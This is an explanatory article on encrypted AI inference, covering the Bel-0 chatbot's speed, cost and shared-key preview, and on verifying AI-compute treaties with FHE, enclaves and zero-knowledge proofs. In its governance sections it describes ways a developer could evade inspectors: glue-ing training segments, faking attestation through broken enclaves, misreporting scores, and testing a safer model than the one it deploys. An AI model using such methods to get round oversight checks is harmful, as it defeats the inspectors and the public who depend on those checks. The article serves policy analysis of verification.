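On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a start-up from the Belgian university KU Leuven, opened an encrypted chatbot called Bel-0 to the public. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first token arrives after 4.8 seconds and the rest follow at 1.7 per second, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. The server also chooses each token under encryption, so the user's device does not have to decrypt the token scores and send back a choice.

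Sylph generated 0.083 tokens per second, which makes Bel-0 about 20 times faster. Some of the difference may come from the hardware, since a B200 can read its memory about five times as fast as the RTX PRO 6000 cards on which Sylph's developers timed prompt processing.

Bel-0 almost always picks the same token as the plain model. Faisal reports that it picked a different one in 0.028% of cases, over 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens. At that rate, about one in ten answers of the maximum length would contain a different token, which can alter everything after it.

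*Current limitations*, a chapter of Belfort's white paper, confirms the speed and lists what the preview can't do. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513, because the encrypted KV cache has to stay in GPU memory. Users can't ask follow-up questions, since the server keeps no history, and only one request can run at a time.

The preview is also not private, although its start page tells visitors that ["only you can read the answer"](Belfort). De Poorter (2026) likewise writes in the launch announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, that only the user holds the key.

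All users of the preview share one secret key, and the white paper's appendix gives the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it. Belfort discloses this and warns users to enter only test data.

The shared key is a shortcut that the method doesn't require, and testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. But a user with a separate key also has to upload about 45 GB of evaluation keys. Faisal estimates that generating them takes about an hour, and uploading them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about another hour. After that, a question and a 100-token answer use about 1.4 MB of traffic in total.

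### What Bel-0 costs

Faisal reports that Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the same model in plaintext and more than 600 times as expensive, and that it produces 2,800 tokens per dollar compared with 5.6 million. The two cost figures don't agree, because 5.6 million divided by 2,800 is 2,000.

The 70-fold overhead measures how long one user waits for generated text. It implies that the plain model produces about 120 tokens per second, or one every 8.4 milliseconds. A B200 can read the weights in about 2 milliseconds, so well-tuned software could run the plain model up to four times faster, which would raise the overhead to nearly 300-fold. The overhead is higher for the first token. Bel-0 takes 4.8 seconds to produce it, about 1,000 to 2,400 times as long as the plain model would take if it reads a full 128-token prompt in 2 to 5 milliseconds.

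Faisal doesn't explain the 600 figure, but it may be the slowdown multiplied by the number of GPUs, which gives 70 × 8 = 560. If so, it is an overhead in GPU time and again assumes a plaintext GPU serving only one user.

The 2,000 figure is closer to the true overhead in money, but it relies on Belfort's estimate of 2,800 tokens per dollar. That estimate assumes several users share one B200, which Belfort doesn't offer yet but plans to in 2027.

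The current preview is much more expensive. If a B200 rents for $3 to $6 an hour, eight of them cost $24 to $48 an hour. They generate 6,120 tokens in that time, or about 130 to 255 tokens per dollar. That is 22,000 to 44,000 times as expensive as the hosted plaintext model, and a 100-token answer costs roughly 40 to 85 cents.

To reach 2,800 tokens per dollar at those prices, Belfort would have to get 11 to 22 times as many tokens from each GPU. Some of that gain should be easy, because splitting one request over eight GPUs is wasteful, as TurboFHE's results show. Sharing a GPU between users is harder, because four sets of evaluation keys would fill a B200's roughly 180 GB of memory. Belfort's plan to issue keys to organisations as well as individuals would help, since colleagues with a common key need only one set and could share ciphertexts.

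### Smaller tasks and redesigned models

The overhead is already low enough for some simpler tasks. Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones since 2024. One feature looks up an unknown caller's number without revealing it to the server. Another identifies landmarks in photos. The phone turns part of the photo into a short vector, and the server only has to compare the encrypted vector with those in its database. Such comparisons need so few multiplications in a row that the server can skip bootstrapping. Google's HEIR, an open-source compiler for FHE programs, includes examples of a similar size, such as a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

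Somewhat larger models are feasible when nobody is waiting for the result. You et al. ran BERT-base on an encrypted 128-token text in 15 seconds on one H100. At that speed, one GPU could process about 5,800 such texts a day. On an older A100, the TurboFHE version takes 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds THOR's developers reported.

Long documents are a problem for any encrypted transformer because the work of attention grows with the square of the length. A 2,048-token text is 16 times as long as a 128-token one but has 256 times as many attention scores. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with a state-space model, which reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Updating the summary one token at a time would take 2,048 multiplications in a row, far too many for the available levels. But the server can merge two successive updates into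 one before computing the summary they apply to. Merging the updates in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, makes the longest chain of multiplications grow only with the logarithm of the length.

FESC processed 2,048 tokens through a 12-layer model in 77.3 minutes on one A100, or 36 minutes on four. That is still 2.3 seconds per token on one GPU, for a model much smaller than Llama, so its advantage is how slowly the overhead grows. FESC also combines FHE with multi-party computation, which it uses for functions such as SiLU. The user's device and the server each hold a share of the data and exchange messages throughout, so the user has to stay online.

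Belfort plans to keep using FHE but change the shape of the transformer. Its next model, Bel-1, is due in 2027 with 27 billion parameters in fewer, wider layers. Fewer layers require fewer sequential rounds of bootstrapping, and wider layers fill ciphertext slots that Llama leaves empty. Belfort then plans to release a 70-billion-parameter model, Bel-2, and dedicated chips. De Poorter aims for encrypted AI to cost less by 2029 than running a model in-house. That is an easier target than matching the price of a hosted plaintext service, because a company's own GPUs often sit idle.

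## Encrypted computation in proposals to verify rules on AI compute

To enforce rules on large-scale AI, an inspector would need to know what a company's chips have been doing, or whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Just as chatbot users want to hide their prompts from the company that runs the model, the company would want to hide its weights, data and code from the inspector, especially one from a rival country. FHE could in principle let the inspector run checks on these secrets without reading them, but the main verification proposals rely on other methods.

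### What the proposals use

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for detecting forbidden training runs:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware saves a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts.
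4. The two sides rerun a few segments of the training and check that each one ends close to the next recorded checkpoint.

The reruns happen on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector learns whether the transcript passed but never sees the transcript.

This system needs few inspections to catch the largest runs. For a developer with 100,000 H100 GPUs, Shavit calculated that 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. He also considered multi-party computation for training models jointly and zero-knowledge proofs for showing that a model ran correctly, but called these methods "nonviable" for large training runs because they were too inefficient. The same objection applies to FHE.

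In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks, which are to check that the declared uses of chips are accurate and allowed, and to check that there are no undeclared uses. To protect secrets, they suggest trusted clusters or confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts and processes data inside a protected area, often called an enclave. The chips work on plaintext in both cases, so both sides have to trust the hardware.

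Other proposals also depend on hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. The design would have to be open source so that rival states could examine it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would monitor the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world to provide raw evidence for later checks.

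Work on testing finished models has also mostly used confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, and Baker and colleagues report that the pilot used this approach. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues also run safety benchmarks inside enclaves, which hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer.

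Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that researchers seem to agree enclaves are more practical than FHE for running models privately.

### What FHE would add

The best argument for FHE is that rivals would not have to trust a chip maker. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a handful of companies own the designs of the chips suitable for verification, which is a problem for any treaty between rivals. With FHE, the developer could give an inspector its encrypted weights, and the inspector could test the model on its own computers. Even if the inspector took those computers apart, it would find only ciphertexts.

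This would take more computation than running Llama on encrypted prompts, because nearly every multiplication by a weight would need key switching. The 16 GB of weights in Llama-3-8B would also grow to about 5 TB at the ratio of 300 estimated earlier.

It is also unclear who should hold the decryption key. A developer who holds it alone can misreport a failed test, while an inspector who holds it can decrypt the weights. The two sides could split the key so that decryption requires both of them, and agree to decrypt only the final score. But the inspector could then submit a ciphertext containing weights and claim it was the score, so the developer would need proof that the ciphertext came from the agreed test.

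With CKKS, even revealing the score is risky, because the noise stays in the result. In the toy example from the first section, the sum was the ciphertext (81, 68), which decrypted to 501 before rounding. An inspector who knew the ciphertext and the unrounded result could solve 68 − 81s = 501 modulo 1000 and find the key, 7. The developer would have to round the result or add fresh noise before releasing it.

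### The cost of checking a sample

With a 10,000-fold overhead in hardware time, near the low end of the estimates for Llama, repeating a training run of 10^26 operations under FHE would take the equivalent of 10^30 operations, or about 32 million years on one H100 at its peak speed. Repeating a random millionth of the run would take the equivalent of 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the original run. A thousand H100s could do that in 12 days. With a 100,000-fold overhead, the same sample would take 10% as much compute as the original run, and with a million-fold overhead it would take as much as the whole run.

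Whether checking a millionth of the run is enough depends on how finely the inspector can divide it. A large run may have about a million training steps, so a millionth could be a single step. If each step can be split into a thousand pieces that can be checked separately, the inspector can instead check 1,000 pieces from all over the run. A developer who falsified 1% of the pieces would almost certainly be caught, since the chance that none of the checked pieces is false is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the developer falsified only 0.01%, the inspector would have about a 10% chance of noticing.

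Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which a developer joins segments of different training runs and presents them as one run. Only the joins are wrong, so a random sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues suggest also running tests that take little compute on every segment, but under FHE even these tests take a lot of compute.

A trusted cluster could rerun the same millionth in about 28 hours on one H100, because it works on plaintext. FHE would therefore require 10,000 times as much computation just to avoid trusting the cluster. Because CKKS is approximate, the inspector would also have to accept larger differences from the recorded checkpoints, which would make cheating harder to detect.

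FHE seems better suited to testing finished models. For example, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^17 operations on a model with 100 billion parameters. With a 10,000-fold overhead, the test would take about 23 days on one H100 at peak speed. Encrypting the weights could make it several times slower, but a government could still afford it.

Neither kind of test would reveal chips that the developer hadn't declared. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data centre could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days. Finding undeclared chips requires chip inspections, power measurements or network monitoring.

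### Confidentiality without correctness

FHE hides data, but it doesn't prove that the server ran the agreed computation. Belfort says Bel-0 has this limitation, since its server could run a different model and return the result as a valid ciphertext. In the toy scheme, a server could ignore the user's ciphertexts and return the pair (0, 500), which decrypts to 5 under any key. In real schemes, a server can disguise such an answer by adding an encryption of zero.

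An inspector could encrypt its test questions and have the developer run the model on them. This takes less computation than encrypting the weights, and the developer can't see what the inspector is testing for. But the developer could run a safer model than the one it sells. If the inspector instead runs the test itself on encrypted weights, it still needs evidence that those weights belong to the model in use.

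Zero-knowledge proofs address this problem. The developer first commits to its weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, then writes the computation as equations in modular arithmetic. It answers random challenges about those equations, and a false claim will almost certainly fail. The inspector can check the proof in seconds without learning the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated benchmark score.

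Producing the proofs is slow, though usually faster than FHE. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects current figures. zkLLM takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens. The plain computation should take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times as long. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

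The company Attestable has reported a much faster prover, which handles 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, that figure is for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. At that rate the sequence would take about five minutes, which is about 150 to 300 times as long as the one or two seconds an H100 could take to process it without a proof.

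Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using proofs to check random samples of a training run. During training, the developer would publish fingerprints of its data, initial weights and intermediate results, while the auditor's device would record the traffic between machines. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that it had carried them out as declared. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mainly because the GPUs have to produce exactly the same result every time.

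They contrast this with an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2% to 10% leaves out the overhead of producing the proofs. Their design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which are both important for frontier AI. They expect a working prototype to take about three years.

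A server can also combine FHE with a proof that it carried out the agreed operations on the ciphertexts, which cryptographers call verifiable FHE. If the overheads multiplied, a factor of 10,000 for FHE and 1,000 for the proof would make ten million, and checking a millionth of a training run would take ten times as much compute as the run itself. The real figure could be lower because both techniques use modular arithmetic, but FHE also involves rounding, which is awkward to prove.

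Hidden checks may require less computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presents two protocols that turn private inference into a form of verified inference by adding a few extra tokens. Because the input is encrypted, the server can't distinguish the check from the rest of it. An inspector could, for instance, mix in questions whose exact answers from the model are already known. A server that used another model for some of the questions would risk detection, although passing such a check is weaker evidence than a proof.

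### Confidential computing and its weaknesses

Confidential computing offers secrecy and evidence of what ran, with far less overhead. Gloria Z explains how a chip provides this evidence through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads and signs a report containing that hash. A user or inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the published code before sending any data.

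The GPU then computes on plaintext, so it loses little speed. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a system that combines H100 enclaves with occasional zero-knowledge checks. In simulations, the system reached 99% of the throughput of an ordinary service, whereas FHE increases GPU time at least several thousandfold. Even so, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research and development before regulators can rely on them.

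Both the secrecy and the evidence depend on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, a physical attack that works against enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an attacker can steal the key that signs Intel's attestations, read or alter the data in the enclave, and still assure the user that the machine is secure. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to protect against.

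An attacker can sometimes imitate an enclave without physical access to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can redirect a connection to a compromised machine while the user's software still receives a valid attestation from a genuine one. The team that found the flaw, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes other vulnerabilities in Meta's system, which Meta has patched.

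Privacy groups doubt that enclaves are good enough for private messages. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem, and are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's own device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post by someone who also wrote an ACLU article on the subject, calls the foundations of confidential computing "shaky", especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta.

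*Trustworthy privacy for AI* argues that Apple could open its enclave-based models to app developers without adding much to the risks users already take when they give apps access to their data. Gloria Z also defends enclaves, arguing that complex systems always have bugs, so a long list of attacks doesn't show that the approach is broken. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix enclaves, but not to fix equipment that only inspectors would use.

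These replies are more convincing for consumer products than for treaties. Under a treaty, the developer may have the chips in its own building for years and a government's help in attacking them. Shavit hoped inspectors would notice tampering because most hardware attacks damage the chip, but TEE.fail may leave the chip intact because it reads the traffic between the processor and its memory. Anyone with access to the manufacturer's signing keys could also forge attestations without touching a chip.

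FHE would solve only part of this problem. It would keep the developer's weights secret from an inspector who has the machine, even if the enclave is broken. But a developer who has the machine could use a broken enclave to fake compliance, and FHE without a proof would not prevent that.

### Screening encrypted prompts

Private AI also makes misuse harder to catch, because a provider that can't read prompts can't see that someone is asking for help with a weapon. Gloria Z describes people who want to ban private AI products for this reason, but she thinks privacy and screening are compatible. An enclave can run a safety classifier on every prompt and pass suspicious ones to a second private system that decides what to do. Attestation lets outsiders confirm that the enclave includes the classifier.

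An FHE server could run a classifier too, but the result would be encrypted under the user's key. The server could still use it to block an answer, by multiplying the answer by an encrypted 0 if the prompt is dangerous and by an encrypted 1 if it is safe. The provider would never learn that it had blocked anything, so it couldn't ban the user or warn the authorities. It would see only the time, size and network address of each request, which is all that Belfort says is visible to its own server.
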